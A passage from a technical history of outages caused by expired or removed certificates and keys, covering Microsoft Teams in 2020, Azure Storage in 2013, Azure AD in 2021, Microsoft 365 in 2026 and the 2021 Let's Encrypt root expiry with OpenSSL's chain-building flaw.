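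An independent service has to supply the timestamp because otherwise a thief with an old key could backdate a new program. With a timestamp, old signatures remain valid after the certificate expires, but it can't be used to make new ones. The verifier has to trust the timestamp service, whose own certificate also expires, though usually much later.

Saint-Andre and Miller asked whether an add-on's signature should have needed to be valid only when Mozilla made it. The case for this is strong for add-ons already on users' computers, because their code had not changed overnight and Mozilla had a separate blocklist for malicious ones. However, Firefox compared the intermediate certificate's expiry date with the current date, so evidence of when Mozilla had signed an add-on would not have helped unless Mozilla also changed that check.

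A timestamp could not have helped the Chromecasts, because the app checks the device's identity anew each time and there is no old signature for a timestamp to keep valid. Logitech's case appears similar. macOS can accept timestamped programs after their certificates expire, but Logitech reportedly also used its certificate to secure messages between parts of its software, and that check failed.

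### Secure Boot certificates

Secure Boot, the check a PC's firmware makes before it starts an operating system, ignores certificate expiry. The firmware holds a list of trusted certificates and runs only start-up software whose signature traces back to one of them. Many PCs rely on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011, the first of which expired in June 2026.

Those PCs still start because their firmware generally does not check the certificates' expiry dates against the clock, so it accepts start-up software that Microsoft signed under the old certificates. A PC's clock depends on a small battery, and if the firmware did check the dates, a flat battery could invalidate every certificate and might stop the machine from starting.

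A PC without the 2023 replacements instead loses access to future security fixes for the start-up process. Microsoft signs new start-up software under the newer certificates, which the old firmware does not recognise. The firmware also accepts additions to its list of forbidden software only from an authorised key, and the certificate for Microsoft's 2011 key is among those that expired in June. The PC still starts normally for its owner, but it can no longer block start-up software that Microsoft later finds unsafe.

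## Microsoft Teams in 2020, and Microsoft's outages before and after it

On 3 February 2020, an authentication certificate expired in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service. Microsoft's engineers found the cause 12 minutes after the first alert, but the company needed almost seven hours to restore service for everyone. A cloud service should be the easiest kind of system to fix when a certificate expires, because the company that holds the certificate also runs the servers. It does not have to get a repair into someone else's telephone network or into millions of browsers.

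### A quick diagnosis and a slow recovery

In Petri's *Teams Certificate Outage Causes Office 365 Tenants Concern*, Tony Redmond, who writes about Office 365, reconstructed the outage from Microsoft's service dashboard and the post-incident report that affected customers received a week later.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| about 13:00 | Users start reporting that they cannot connect |
| 13:44 | Alerts reach Microsoft's engineers |
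| 13:56 | Engineers identify an expired authentication certificate |
| 14:13 | Microsoft posts its first notice to customers |
| 15:03 | Microsoft tells customers the cause |
| 15:40 | Engineers deploy a new certificate |
| 16:20 | A surge of reconnections hits a safety limit, which Microsoft raises |
| 17:14 | Engineers begin restarting selected components |
| 19:50 | Engineers send the remaining users' traffic to other servers |
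| 20:06 | Microsoft reports that service is largely back |
| 20:30 | Microsoft closes the incident |

An expired certificate is easy to recognise for anyone who can read it, because the file contains the expiry date and software that rejects the certificate usually reports why. O2's engineers could not see the certificate inside Ericsson's software, and had needed about 12 hours to find a fix.

Microsoft took another 1 hour and 44 minutes to put a new certificate into service, and the outage then continued for almost five hours, partly because of the returning users. Another reason was probably that some components had not loaded the new certificate, because Redmond thinks the engineers restarted them so that they would load it. Even after the restarts, some users could not connect until Microsoft moved their traffic to additional servers.

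Redmond thought the worst effect was the loss of calls and meetings. People could still send email and open their Teams files through SharePoint, the Microsoft document service that stores them. Microsoft had committed to keeping Office 365 available 99.9% of the time, but Redmond expected the outage to have little effect on the service's overall availability because it was short and Teams had few users compared with Office 365 as a whole.

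### Live tokens as a buffer

Many people kept using Teams throughout the outage. According to Microsoft, only people whose authentication token had expired could not connect. Users get an access token when they sign in, and the service accepts it until it expires, so a broken sign-in system does not affect them until then.

Redmond reported in Petri that none of his own devices needed to sign in again that day. He noticed the outage only when he tried to switch to another organisation's Teams, which presumably required a new token.

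How long this buffer lasts depends on the lifetime of the tokens. Suppose tokens last eight hours, users renew them at an even rate, and the sign-in system breaks down for two hours. About a quarter of the tokens will expire (2 ÷ 8), and the other three-quarters of users can keep working. If tokens lasted one hour, everybody would be locked out within the first hour. Firefox's daily check of its add-ons had a similar effect in 2019, spreading the failures over a day.

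The buffer also makes the start of an outage harder to see. Reports of trouble with Teams began around 13:00 and peaked around 16:00, after Microsoft had deployed the new certificate. Expiring tokens would produce a gradual rise like this, but the American working day was also starting, so more people were trying to sign in.

The buffer carries the usual security risk of a long token lifetime. If a service relies only on the expiry date in the token, the two extra hours of access that users get during a breakdown also go to anyone who has stolen a token, and to an employee whose access an administrator has just withdrawn.

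### When everyone reconnects at once

During a sign-in outage, users lose access one by one as their tokens expire. When the system works again, they all try to sign back in at once unless engineers stagger their return.

In the example with eight-hour tokens, about 1% of users would normally need a new token in any five minutes (5 ÷ 480). After a two-hour outage, 25% of users are waiting for one. If they all try again within five minutes of service returning, the sign-in system has to handle 24 times its usual load. This multiple is the length of the outage divided by the time over which people return (120 ÷ 5). It stops growing once the outage has lasted eight hours, because by then every user's token has expired. If engineers take three hours to install a certificate instead of one, the surge is therefore three times as large.

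Throttling protects a service from overload by limiting how many connections it accepts in a given time, but a limit that suits an ordinary day keeps people out when a large share of users returns at once. This happened in Teams at 16:20, and Microsoft raised the limit to let users in faster. Raising it too far would have risked another failure. Client programs can help by waiting a random time before retrying, which spreads their requests over, say, half an hour instead of a single minute.

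Microsoft 365, the current name for the suite that includes Teams, had a much worse surge on 12 November 2026, during an outage unrelated to expiry. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in Windows that made the gateway servers of Exchange Online, its email service, stop responding under heavy load. Recovery was slow because the waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed each server that came back, according to a post by Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, reported in WOKV's *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026). O2 had restored its network in stages to avoid this kind of overload.

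### A renewed certificate that never reached the servers

Redmond called the Teams outage embarrassing, partly because observers had thought Microsoft no longer mishandled certificates. Seven years earlier, expired certificates had stopped Azure Storage, where Microsoft's cloud customers keep their data.

The failure began at 12:29 Pacific time (20:29 UTC) on 22 February 2013 and affected every region worldwide. The expired certificates stopped only connections that used HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol, which requires the server to present a valid certificate. Plain HTTP uses no certificate and kept working, so some customers switched to it. Their programs ran again, but their data crossed the internet unencrypted. InfoQ (2013) pointed out that the switch helped only customers who could tolerate the lack of encryption.

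Microsoft (2013) published a detailed analysis, written by Mike Neil, a general manager of Windows Azure, which shows that the team responsible had renewed the certificates more than six weeks before they expired. Azure kept its certificates in an internal system called the Secret Store. The normal procedure had these steps:

1. The Secret Store scanned its certificates every week and began to alert the team that owned a certificate 180 days before it expired.
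2. The team obtained a new certificate and recorded it in the Secret Store.
3. The team also included the certificate in the next version of its service.
4. Azure's deployment system installed that version on the servers.

Microsoft's teams completed this procedure hundreds of times a month. On 7 January 2013, the storage team updated three certificates in the Secret Store and added them to a future release, but forgot to mark the release as containing certificates. Releases with a higher priority went first. The new certificates had still not been deployed on 22 February, 46 days later, when the old ones expired.

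Nobody received a further warning in those 46 days. The Secret Store based its alerts on the certificates in its own database, so the alerts stopped once the team had put new certificates there, even though the storage servers were still using the old ones. A longer renewal margin, even half a year, would not have solved the problem, because the warnings would still have stopped as soon as somebody updated the database. A check that connected to the storage servers and read the certificate they presented would have kept warning the team until the last day.

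Each of the three main types of storage had its own certificate, but all regions used the same three certificates, which expired within three minutes of one another. Having many data centres therefore did not protect Azure, just as having two switching centres had not protected SoftBank.

### Installing a certificate against the automation

Monitoring detected the Azure failure after 15 minutes, and engineers quickly traced it to the expired certificates. They then spent more than five and a half hours, until 18:22, developing and testing a way to replace them.

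Azure's deployment system, the Fabric Controller, updates servers in groups so that customers notice nothing, and a worldwide release takes many hours. That was too slow, so engineers decided to replace the certificate on each server directly. However, the Fabric Controller keeps a description of what every server should contain, including the identity of its certificates, and tries to restore any server that differs, such as one with a manually installed certificate. The engineers had to find a procedure that worked despite this and did not disturb the customers who were still connected over HTTP.

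They also tested the procedure thoroughly, because they had learned from an earlier outage that a hasty repair can cause another failure. The tests found several faults. Installation started in one American data centre at 19:20 and finished worldwide at 22:45. Microsoft declared the service healthy at 00:09, after 11 hours and 40 minutes.

Over the next day, Microsoft deployed a complete new release of the storage service so that the Fabric Controller's description matched the certificates on the servers. *Windows Azure Service Disruption from Expired Certificate* (Martin), the company's first notice, therefore gives 20:00 on 23 February as the time of full restoration, though most customers had service by the night before.

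Other services that stored their data in Azure failed too. Team Foundation Service, a Microsoft product for software developers, was down for nine hours, according to InfoQ. Microsoft credited customers using the affected services 25% of their charges for the billing period.

Microsoft promised changes that addressed most of what had gone wrong. It said it would monitor the certificates on live servers as well as those in the Secret Store, and treat any live certificate with less than three months left as an incident. It would automatically track releases that contained certificates, and practise emergency replacements. It would also look for ways to give different regions certificates with different expiry dates, so that a missed renewal would stop only part of the service.

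The last idea, staggering expiry dates, is the most interesting because it is based on the assumption that someone will eventually miss a renewal. More separate renewals create more chances for a mistake, but each mistake does less damage, and after the first one engineers know to check the other certificates. This is a good tradeoff for a service that customers expect to reach from somewhere at all times.

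### When automation removes the wrong key

Petri reported that after the Teams outage, Microsoft promised to rotate certificates automatically and to schedule manual renewals where that was impossible. Rotation means replacing an old credential with a new one. Automatic rotation doesn't depend on someone remembering a date, but it can fail in other ways. A failure involving keys in Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing them, had caused Teams' first major outage, in 2019.

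Retiring the old credential is the riskier half of a rotation, as an outage on 15 March 2021 showed. It began in Azure Active Directory, the system through which people sign in to Microsoft's cloud services and to many other companies' applications. Azure Active Directory signs each token with a private key. It also publishes a list of the matching public keys, and applications download the list to check the tokens they receive. A safe replacement of such a key has to happen in a particular order:

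1. Add the new public key to the published list.
2. Wait until every application has downloaded the new list.
3. Start signing tokens with the new private key.
4. Wait until the last token signed with the old key has expired, and then remove the old public key.

Switching to a new key too soon makes applications reject valid tokens, while waiting too long causes no outage and only gives a thief who has the old key more time to use it.

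In 2021, an automated system removed old keys on a schedule. Microsoft had marked one key "retain" because it needed the key for longer than usual during a complicated migration between clouds. A bug made the software ignore this mark and remove the key, according to the preliminary analysis summarised in MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts preliminary Root Cause Analysis for yesterday's major Microsoft 365 outage*. The published list of keys changed at 19:00 UTC. As applications downloaded it, they stopped trusting every token signed with the missing key. Users lost access to services including Teams, Exchange, SharePoint and Azure's administration site, according to Mackie's *What Happened with This Week's Azure AD Outage* (2021). ZDNet's *Microsoft's latest cloud authentication outage* adds Xbox Live.

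A schedule triggered this outage, but the tokens had not expired. Applications rejected them because the issuer had withdrawn the key, so the effect was closer to an accidental revocation than to an expiry.

The difference had two practical consequences. First, users with valid tokens could carry on during the Teams outage, but in 2021 applications rejected even valid tokens. Second, Microsoft could undo the 2021 mistake by putting the key back on the list, whereas an expired certificate has to be replaced. Microsoft restored the key at 21:05, about two hours after removing it.

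After Microsoft restored the list, services recovered at different times, because applications keep a copy and download a fresh one only from time to time. These copies had also slowed the spread of the error. Some of Microsoft's storage systems kept the wrong list until engineers forced them to refresh it, and the last customers recovered at 09:25 the next morning.

Microsoft was already adding safeguards against this type of accident. It had finished those for adding a key but did not expect to finish those for removing one until the middle of 2021, according to ZDNet. The company said an authentication outage in September 2020 belonged to the same class of risks. With hindsight, it should have protected removal first. A faulty new key does little harm while the old one still works, but removing a key in use locks people out as soon as applications pick up the change.

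An automated rotation can also stop halfway. Beyond Identity, a sign-in technology company, described such a case in *Unplanned Configuration Change*. A planned deployment triggered a key rotation, which failed unnoticed but did no damage because it left the old arrangement intact. More than 24 hours later, the company's cloud provider triggered another rotation, which completed only one of several steps and left the systems in an inconsistent state. Engineers learned of the problem from an alert when applications began to fail.

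A rotation system should therefore either finish or return to its starting state, and in either case it should raise an alarm if the new credential is not in use. Even so, manual renewal is not a better choice for a company with hundreds of renewals a month. The only step that failed in Azure's process in 2013 was one that relied on a person remembering to set a mark. But an automated system spreads mistakes as efficiently as correct changes, so its operators need to roll out removals gradually and check the result in the applications that rely on the key.

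### The Microsoft 365 outage of August 2026

Six years after the Teams outage, an error message about an expired certificate appeared again during a much larger failure, though Microsoft did not confirm that expiry was the cause. IsDown's *Users may experience issues when utilizing multiple Microsoft 365 services* (2026) collects Microsoft's updates, which give the start time as 15:08 UTC on 31 August 2026. The outage first affected Exchange Online and then turned out to involve Teams, SharePoint, the file store OneDrive, the security products Defender XDR and Purview, the AI assistant Copilot and several other services.

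The University of Pennsylvania's *Microsoft's Incident Report for PennO365* (2026) logs Microsoft's notices during the investigation. Microsoft announced at 15:55 UTC that it was looking into the problem, and by 16:34 it had linked the failures to authentication. Two hours later it described the cause as an issue in a "core authentication configuration" that several services used. At 20:36 its engineers were still investigating why authentication components were not deploying as expected, and they considered undoing a recent update.

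From 22:40 Microsoft re-applied the components to a sample of servers, then to more. As in 2020, it restarted parts of the system to make the change take effect, and some servers accepted it less readily than hoped. Availability was above 99% by the morning of 2 September, according to the company's statement in International Business Times' *Microsoft 365 Down?*. On the afternoon of 3 September, Microsoft found that part of its repair had never reached a small share of the servers, and at 18:24 UTC it reported that every service had recovered. Suped's *Microsoft 365 outage disrupts Exchange Online mail flow* (2026) puts the recovery at 10:00 that day, but Microsoft's updates still listed problems with Outlook several hours later.

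The claim about a certificate comes from a reader of the German technology blog Born's Tech and Windows World, which reported it in *EX1464935* (2026). The reader's customers could not reach their email, and when he tried to change a setting for one of them, Exchange returned a message that a particular certificate had expired. The blog's headline called this a forgotten renewal. Based on that message, the trade magazine IT-Administrator gave an expired certificate as the reason for the outage in *Microsoft-365-Ausfall wegen abgelaufenem Zertifikat* (2026). Everywan's *Six Microsoft 365 services went down together* traced the claim back to the blog and warned that the certificate might have been only a symptom.

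Messageware (2026), a security company, wrote in the days after the outage that Microsoft had never confirmed the theory. According to Suped, Microsoft issued a post-incident report later in September, but the public summary of the incident does not identify an expired certificate as the cause. Expiry is therefore a plausible explanation based on one error message.

The message and Microsoft's description could both be right. In 2013, Azure had new certificates, but they did not reach its servers before the old ones expired. If the "authentication components" of 2026 included certificates, a failed deployment could likewise have left an old one on some servers. A recent update might also have restored an outdated certificate. Both possibilities fit the evidence better than a forgotten renewal. If Microsoft had forgotten to renew a shared certificate, every server that used it should have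 failed, and engineers would have had to obtain a new one. Microsoft instead reported that components had failed to deploy to part of its infrastructure, and it repaired the fault by applying them again. But the certificate in the message may have had nothing to do with the main fault.

Whatever its cause, the 2026 outage removed the alternatives that Teams users had in 2020. Redmond noted in 2020 that people could still use email and SharePoint, and wondered what would happen if one of those failed at the same time as Teams. In 2026, Teams, email and SharePoint failed together because they depended on the same authentication system.

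Everywan, a firm that runs computer systems for other businesses, explained why it is a mistake to treat such services as independent, as companies often do when planning for outages. If two services are each unavailable 0.1% of the time, they will be down at the same time for about 32 seconds a year if their failures are unrelated, but for almost nine hours a year if all their failures come from a shared component. Each service's guarantee is the same in both cases, so a customer cannot tell from it whether the failures are related.

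A mail server that cannot deliver a message normally keeps it and tries again, so many delayed emails arrived once Exchange had recovered. Suped explains that if delivery keeps failing, the sending server eventually stops trying and returns the message to its author, who then has to send it again. Retry periods vary between servers, and some could run out during a three-day outage.

The shared authentication system also made the outage harder for customers to manage. Thousands of failed sign-ins can look like an attack with stolen passwords, and the outage also affected Defender XDR, one of the tools a company would use to tell the difference. Everywan found no public evidence that anyone had exploited this. Some customers also could not open the admin centre, where Microsoft had told them to look for news of the outage.

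## The Let's Encrypt root expiry of September 2021

On 30 September 2021, DST Root CA X3, an old root certificate that had helped Let's Encrypt's certificates gain acceptance, expired. Let's Encrypt had been announcing the change for more than two years, but products from Google, Microsoft and many other companies still failed. The websites' own certificates were valid, and much of the failing software already held another root that could have verified them. A company can install a new certificate on its own servers, but an authority whose root expires does not control the lists of trusted roots in other companies' phones, browsers and appliances, or the certificate chains on other people's servers.

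### Why a new authority borrows trust

A new certificate authority is of little use until most devices trust its root, which takes years. Browser and operating system makers have to accept the root, and then people have to install a version that contains it. The usual solution, according to *Standing on Our Own Two Feet* (Hoffman-Andrews, 2020), is to ask an established authority for a cross-signature. When Let's Encrypt launched in 2015, it got one from IdenTrust, the owner of DST Root CA X3, which all the major platforms already trusted. Let's Encrypt also created its own root, ISRG Root X1, named after the Internet Security Research Group, which runs the authority. Many platforms accepted this root around 2016.

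IdenTrust took a risk by cross-signing Let's Encrypt, because an authority that cross-signs another becomes responsible for everything the other does. *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* (2020) lists three possible effects of a cross-signature: it can extend trust to software that lacks the new root, extend how long software trusts a key, or add a backup path in case one fails. Let's Encrypt wanted the first effect in 2015 and needed the second by 2021.

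Let's Encrypt had meant to switch to its own root, ISRG Root X1, well before the other authority's root it relied on expired. Let's Encrypt (2019) announced the move and later postponed it to September 2020 and then to January 2021, because too few Android phones had received the new root. Versions of Android before 7.1.1 do not contain it. Phone makers and mobile carriers modify each version of Android before passing it on, and often decide that updating older phones is not worth the work.

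Hoffman-Andrews reported that 33.8% of Android devices ran such versions in September 2020, but these devices produced only 1 to 5% of the traffic to large sites. Simon Hearne found that 12% of visits from Android devices that November came from the old versions, ranging from 8.2% in the United States to 17% in Russia. The figures are compatible if people with old phones browse less, and the 1 to 5% figure is lower still because it includes visits from computers. Let's Encrypt was reluctant to cut these people off because many could not afford a new phone every few years.

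### The Android arrangement

In November 2020, Hoffman-Andrews thought another cross-signature was unlikely. Six weeks later, Aas and Gable (2020) announced one in *Extending Android Device Compatibility for Let's Encrypt Certificates*. IdenTrust would use DST Root CA X3 to sign ISRG Root X1 itself. Unusually, the signature was valid until 30 September 2024, three years after DST Root CA X3 expired.

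This worked because verifiers do not have to check a root's end date, and Android's developers had deliberately chosen not to check it. Old phones would therefore accept DST Root CA X3 after it expired, for as long as it stayed on their list of trusted roots, and phones that get no updates never remove anything from that list.

From then on, a website could use either of two chains:

- The short chain leads from the website's certificate to R3, the intermediate that signed it, and from R3 to ISRG Root X1.
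- The long chain leads from the website's certificate to R3, then to a cross-signed copy of ISRG Root X1, and finally to DST Root CA X3.

ISRG Root X1 appears in both chains because, like Mozilla's add-on intermediate in 2019, it has two certificates with the same name and public key. One is self-signed, as is normal for a root. IdenTrust signed the other, which serves as an intermediate. A phone from 2015 can use only the long chain, while an up-to-date browser can stop at the first key it trusts. Let's Encrypt made the long chain the default, although the extra certificate made every new connection slightly slower.

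Man Ho, of the firm Certizen, suggested on Mozilla's security mailing list that the plan might lead new certificate authorities to buy expired roots, which their owners would probably sell more readily than live ones. He added that existing authorities could keep signing with a root after its end date and never replace it. Let's Encrypt and IdenTrust had asked their auditors and the browser makers to review the plan, which limited the danger in this case. The old phones were also no less safe than before, because they ignored the root's end date and a thief with IdenTrust's key could have used it against them even without the new signature.

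### 29 September: an intermediate that servers should not have been sending

R3 also existed in two versions with the same key. DST Root CA X3 signed the older version, which expired on 29 September 2021 at 19:21:40 UTC. ISRG Root X1 signed the newer one, which was valid until 2025.

The British security researcher Scott Helme expected nothing to happen when the older version of the R3 intermediate certificate expired. Let's Encrypt had supplied the newer R3 by default since 4 May, and its website certificates lasted 90 days. Every certificate issued before that date had therefore expired by 2 August, and each site should have received the newer R3 with its next certificate. But many servers were sending a new website certificate with the old intermediate, which Helme found hard to explain.

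One likely explanation is that renewal software replaced the website's certificate but not the rest of the chain. Let's Encrypt (2023) listed three such faults that it had seen. Some programs never downloaded the chain and sent only the website's certificate, some always sent a hard-coded chain, and others downloaded the chain once and never again. Helme reported a different problem with Microsoft's web server IIS, which kept using the expired R3 until somebody restarted it.

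Users saw a message that a certificate had expired, and many reported it to the site's owner. Owners who then checked the site's own certificate found it still valid. Chrome on Helme's Windows computer could still open the same sites because it found the newer R3 by itself. A browser can do this, though few other programs try, by keeping intermediates it has seen elsewhere or by downloading the missing one from an address given in the certificate.

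An expired copy of R3 on the client could also cause the failure. Catchpoint, which monitors websites by connecting to them from many places, reported in *SSL issue with Let's Encrypt certificates* (2021) that its Windows machines held such a copy, distributed by Microsoft. Internet Explorer and Chrome were unaffected on those machines, but monitors based on cURL, which programs use to fetch web pages, relied on the expired copy and failed. Catchpoint removed it and closed the incident at 06:06 UTC the next morning, saying it did not expect any issues from the root due to expire that day.

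Most sites recovered by renewing their certificate and installing the full certificate chain that came with it. So many did this at once that Let's Encrypt issued certificates more slowly for a time.

### 30 September: how OpenSSL chose the wrong path

DST Root CA X3 expired at 14:01:15 UTC. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, had removed the root from its list of trusted certificates a few days earlier to avoid trouble. As a result, HetrixTools (2021), another monitoring company, saw certificate failures increase from 24 September.

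Devices without ISRG Root X1 could no longer verify Let's Encrypt's certificates, except for the old Android phones. These failures were predictable from a device's age. The more surprising failures happened in software that had ISRG Root X1 but used version 1.0.2 or earlier of the OpenSSL encryption library.

Suppose a program with OpenSSL 1.0.2 connects to a website that sends the long chain. The program's list of roots contains both ISRG Root X1 and the expired DST Root CA X3. The library then builds a chain as follows:

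1. It starts with the website's certificate and looks for the issuer among the certificates that the server sent. It finds R3.
2. It looks for R3's issuer in the same place and finds the cross-signed copy of ISRG Root X1.
3. It looks for the issuer of that copy. The server did not send one, so the library turns to its own list and finds DST Root CA X3.
4. It checks the dates, sees that this root has expired and rejects the connection.

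If the library had checked its own list first at step 2, it would have found the self-signed ISRG Root X1 and completed a valid chain. OpenSSL has checked its own list first since version 1.1.0, released more than four years before the expiry, because a setting called "trusted first" is always on. Version 1.0.2 checked the server's certificates first, and after reaching an expired root it did not try another path.

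The failures therefore occurred because the expired root, DST Root CA X3, was still in the list of trusted roots. If it had not been there, the library would have found no trusted root on the path leading to it and would have fallen back on ISRG Root X1.

Let's Encrypt had described the flaw in January 2021, eight months ahead, and published a table of which clients would fail. It also named two other libraries with the same flaw, LibreSSL before version 3.2.0 and GnuTLS before 3.6.14. The choice for a website after the root's expiry was this:

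| Client | Long chain (default) | Short chain |
|---|---|---|
| Android 4.0 up to, but not including, 7.1.1 | Works | Fails |
| Android 7.1.1 or later | Works | Works |
| OpenSSL 1.0.x with ISRG Root X1 | Fails | Works |
| OpenSSL 1.1.0 or later with ISRG Root X1 | Works | Works |
| Any OpenSSL without ISRG Root X1 | Fails | Fails |

No certificate chain worked with both old phones and old versions of OpenSSL. Let's Encrypt chose one that worked on the phones, saying this helped the most people. The choice is easy to defend because owners of old phones usually cannot update them, while companies that run OpenSSL on their servers usually can update it. Those companies also had good reason to update, since the OpenSSL project had fixed more than 60 security holes in the previous four years.

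### Three workarounds

OpenSSL published three workarounds before the expiry, for people who could not upgrade to a newer version.

The simplest workaround was to delete DST Root CA X3 from the client's list of trusted roots and add ISRG Root X1 if it was missing. The OpenSSL project saw no drawback except the work. Someone had to make the change on every machine that connected to the affected sites, and the procedure differed between operating systems.

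OpenSSL 1.0.2 already had a "trusted first" setting that solved the problem when switched on. But it was off by default, and most programs built on the library gave users no way to change it, so developers had to change their code. OpenSSL promised a release in which the setting could be on by default, but only for customers who paid for premium support.

Alternatively, a website owner could send the short chain. This fixed the connection for every OpenSSL client that had ISRG Root X1, without changes to the clients, but it cut off the old Android phones that the long chain was meant to support.

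Renewing a certificate that had worked the day before did not help, because the new one came with the same long chain. Catchpoint's *Lessons From An Internet Outage* (2021) describes how one of the company's engineers discovered this on a test server and edited the chain by hand. The article also claims that nothing could be done on the client, but OpenSSL's first two workarounds are applied on the client. Its advice to change the server makes more sense for a company that cannot reconfigure its customers' clients.

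Deleting the expired root did not work everywhere. Fortinet, which makes network security equipment, removed it from its devices' lists of trusted certificates, but the devices still rejected affected sites. Fortinet blamed the certificate field that gives an address for downloading the issuer's certificate. The devices were apparently using it to fetch the expired root again. Such downloads can also help a browser find a valid certificate path, so their effect depends on how the software handles an expired certificate.

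### Who lost service

Helme collected reports from companies and users about the root's expiry. His list includes the online shop platform Shopify, the accounting service Xero, the hosting companies OVH, Heroku, Netlify and DigitalOcean, Amazon's cloud service AWS, Cloudflare and Wikimedia. PortSwigger's *Back on the chain gang* reports that systems using OpenSSL 1.0.2 accounted for most of the problems logged by the time it was published. Helme told PortSwigger that the library certainly seemed to be the cause at Google and AWS, and probably at Microsoft.

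Not every company listed as affected had confirmed a problem, and some of the trouble came from other firms' services, according to SecurityWeek's *Expired Let's Encrypt Root Certificate Causes Problems for Many Companies* (2021). TechRadar's *Top websites see outages as Let's Encrypt's CA certificate expires* attributes Slack's outage at about the same time to a fault in the signed records that let computers look up its address, although press reports linked the outage to the expiry.

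The first widely reported failure was in Google Cloud Monitoring, which companies use to check that their servers are up. It reported every server with a Let's Encrypt certificate as down, even though the servers were healthy, because it could not verify their certificates. Soon afterwards, Microsoft's Azure Application Gateway, which passes visitors' requests on to a company's servers, stopped connecting to servers with these certificates, so visitors could not reach the sites behind it.

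StatusCake, a smaller monitoring service, also raised false alarms. According to Pingoru's *StatusCake incident* (2021), a copy of the company's status page, StatusCake admitted 49 minutes after the expiry that it had never added the new root to its systems, and it finished correcting them at 01:01 UTC.

Catchpoint began investigating 39 minutes after the root expired, about eight hours after it had written that it expected no issues. It repaired its newer monitors that day, but those on an older version of its software took much longer, and it did not mark its page for this second incident as resolved until 2 December. It offered customers a setting that ignored certificate errors, but this made the monitors accept invalid certificates as well as valid ones. It also warned them that repairing its monitors would stop the alarms without fixing the problem for anyone else. A customer's program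 that used the same old library as a monitor would also fail to reach the site, so an alarm that was false for people with browsers might be true for other software.

This split between browsers and other programs made the failure hard to notice, because a person checking the site by hand would see nothing wrong. James Lawrie explained in *SSL rollover* (2021), a message to an outages mailing list, that on systems such as Debian 8 and 9 the browser would work while programs that fetched data from other services might fail. The hosting company Engine Yard had this problem with programs on its older systems and took more than three days to release a fix, according to Pingoru's *Engine Yard incident* (2021).

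At Britain's Ministry of Justice, staff computers rejected sites on the ministry's own hosting platform. The ministry's *Incident on 2021-09-30* (2021) estimates that this could have affected 300 caseworkers and thousands of other staff during office hours. Staff could switch to Firefox, which has its own list of roots, and the ministry received hardly any complaints. Contractors installed the new root on the computers the next day. Afterwards, the platform's team asked how it could get announcements about the components it relied on, and whether it should stop using Let's Encrypt.

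Nobody appears to have measured what share of connections failed. Helme thought the expiry had gone well overall, and Vijayan's *6 Lessons From the Expiration of the Let's Encrypt Root Certificate* reports less disruption than expected. Josh Aas, the head of Let's Encrypt, told ZDNet (in an article reposted by The Cyber Post) that years of planning had prevented much worse disruption. This is plausible, though he was defending his own organisation's work. The evidence suggests there were many short or partial failures, mostly in software that runs unattended.

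The long notice did not reach everyone who needed it. On 29 September, the day before the expiry, Mozilla engineer Benjamin Beurdouche warned colleagues about it and wrote that his team had noticed it "quite recently" (*Expiration of IdenTrust "DST Root CA X3"*, 2021). Mozilla had added ISRG Root X1 to Firefox in 2016, so only people with very old versions were at risk. It is less surprising that companies with OpenSSL somewhere in their products overlooked the date, given that a browser maker did too.

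### The same flaw in May 2020

Sixteen months earlier, on 30 May 2020, another old root had expired with the same effect: AddTrust External CA Root, owned by the certificate authority Sectigo. Sectigo had a newer root, USERTrust RSA Certification Authority, with a cross-signature from the AddTrust root so that old devices would trust it. Many servers still sent the longer chain leading to the AddTrust root, and many clients had both roots.

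Programs using OpenSSL 1.1.0 or later stopped at USERTrust and kept working. Those using 1.0.x followed the server's chain to the expired AddTrust certificate, and validation failed. The payment companies Stripe and Spreedly and the streaming company Roku had outages. Ryan Sleevi, an engineer at Google, then published a detailed explanation of how software should search for a certificate path, and Ian Haken of Netflix wrote a set of tests to find libraries that do this badly.

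Let's Encrypt's planners knew all this. When they announced the Android arrangement, a member of their forum asked in *Questions re: Extending Android Device Compatibility* whether old versions of OpenSSL would reject the new chain. Aaron Gable of Let's Encrypt confirmed on Mozilla's mailing list that they would, and cited the AddTrust outages as evidence that newer versions would accept it. Another forum member hoped that the AddTrust outages had already led operators to fix the vulnerable systems.

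The AddTrust expiry had led to only a partial fix. A company could recover from it by deleting that one root or shortening one chain, but OpenSSL would still fail at the next expired root. Upgrading OpenSSL would have removed the flaw for good, but a company that has just restored service has little reason to take on a larger change. OpenSSL 1.0.2 had been out of ordinary support since December 2019, before either expiry.

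Böck (2021), in *Expiration of DST Root CA causes problems with Let's Encrypt certificates*, concluded that software bugs and misconfigured servers had caused the problems and that none were Let's Encrypt's fault. That is fair as a judgement of blame, but Let's Encrypt's choice of default chain also contributed. Many of the OpenSSL clients that failed on 30 September would have kept working if Let's Encrypt had made the short chain its default. It knowingly accepted their failure so that old phones would keep accepting its certificates for three more years.

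### The end of the cross-signature in 2024

Let's Encrypt did not ask for another extension of the cross-signature. By July 2023, 93.9% of Android devices trusted ISRG Root X1, up from 66% when it made the arrangement. Android 14 would also be able to update its list of roots without a full system update. Dropping the cross-signature would save money and cut the certificate data sent in each connection by more than 40%.

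This time Let's Encrypt withdrew the long chain before the cross-signature expired. It stopped supplying the chain by default on 8 February 2024 and stopped offering it at all on 6 June. The last 90-day certificates supplied with that chain expired by 4 September, and the cross-signature expired on 30 September. Any site that installed its chains properly had therefore switched at least 26 days before the cross-signature expired, and old phones lost access to different sites at different times over several months.

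In the forum thread *Support for Android 5.x/6.x/7.x after DST Root CA X3 expiration*, a site owner asked whether he could manually add the cross-signed certificate to his chain and rely on old phones to ignore its expiry date. But those phones ignored expiry dates only on root certificates, and the cross-signed certificate was an intermediate. Let's Encrypt advised people with such phones to install Firefox.

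Let's Encrypt predicted that 30 September 2024 would cause no problems for most people. It seems to have been right, since no wave of reports like that of 2021 followed. But the lack of reports is weak evidence about whether old phones kept working, because someone whose eight-year-old phone stops opening websites may blame the phone, and site operators would see only a gradual fall in visits.

### New cross-signatures in 2026

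Let's Encrypt has now been running long enough to use its own older roots to establish trust in new ones. In September 2025 it created two new roots, YE and YR, and cross-signed them with its existing roots so that devices would accept them immediately. On 8 May 2026 it found that these cross-signatures lacked a field that browser makers had required since June 2025, according to its report *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026).

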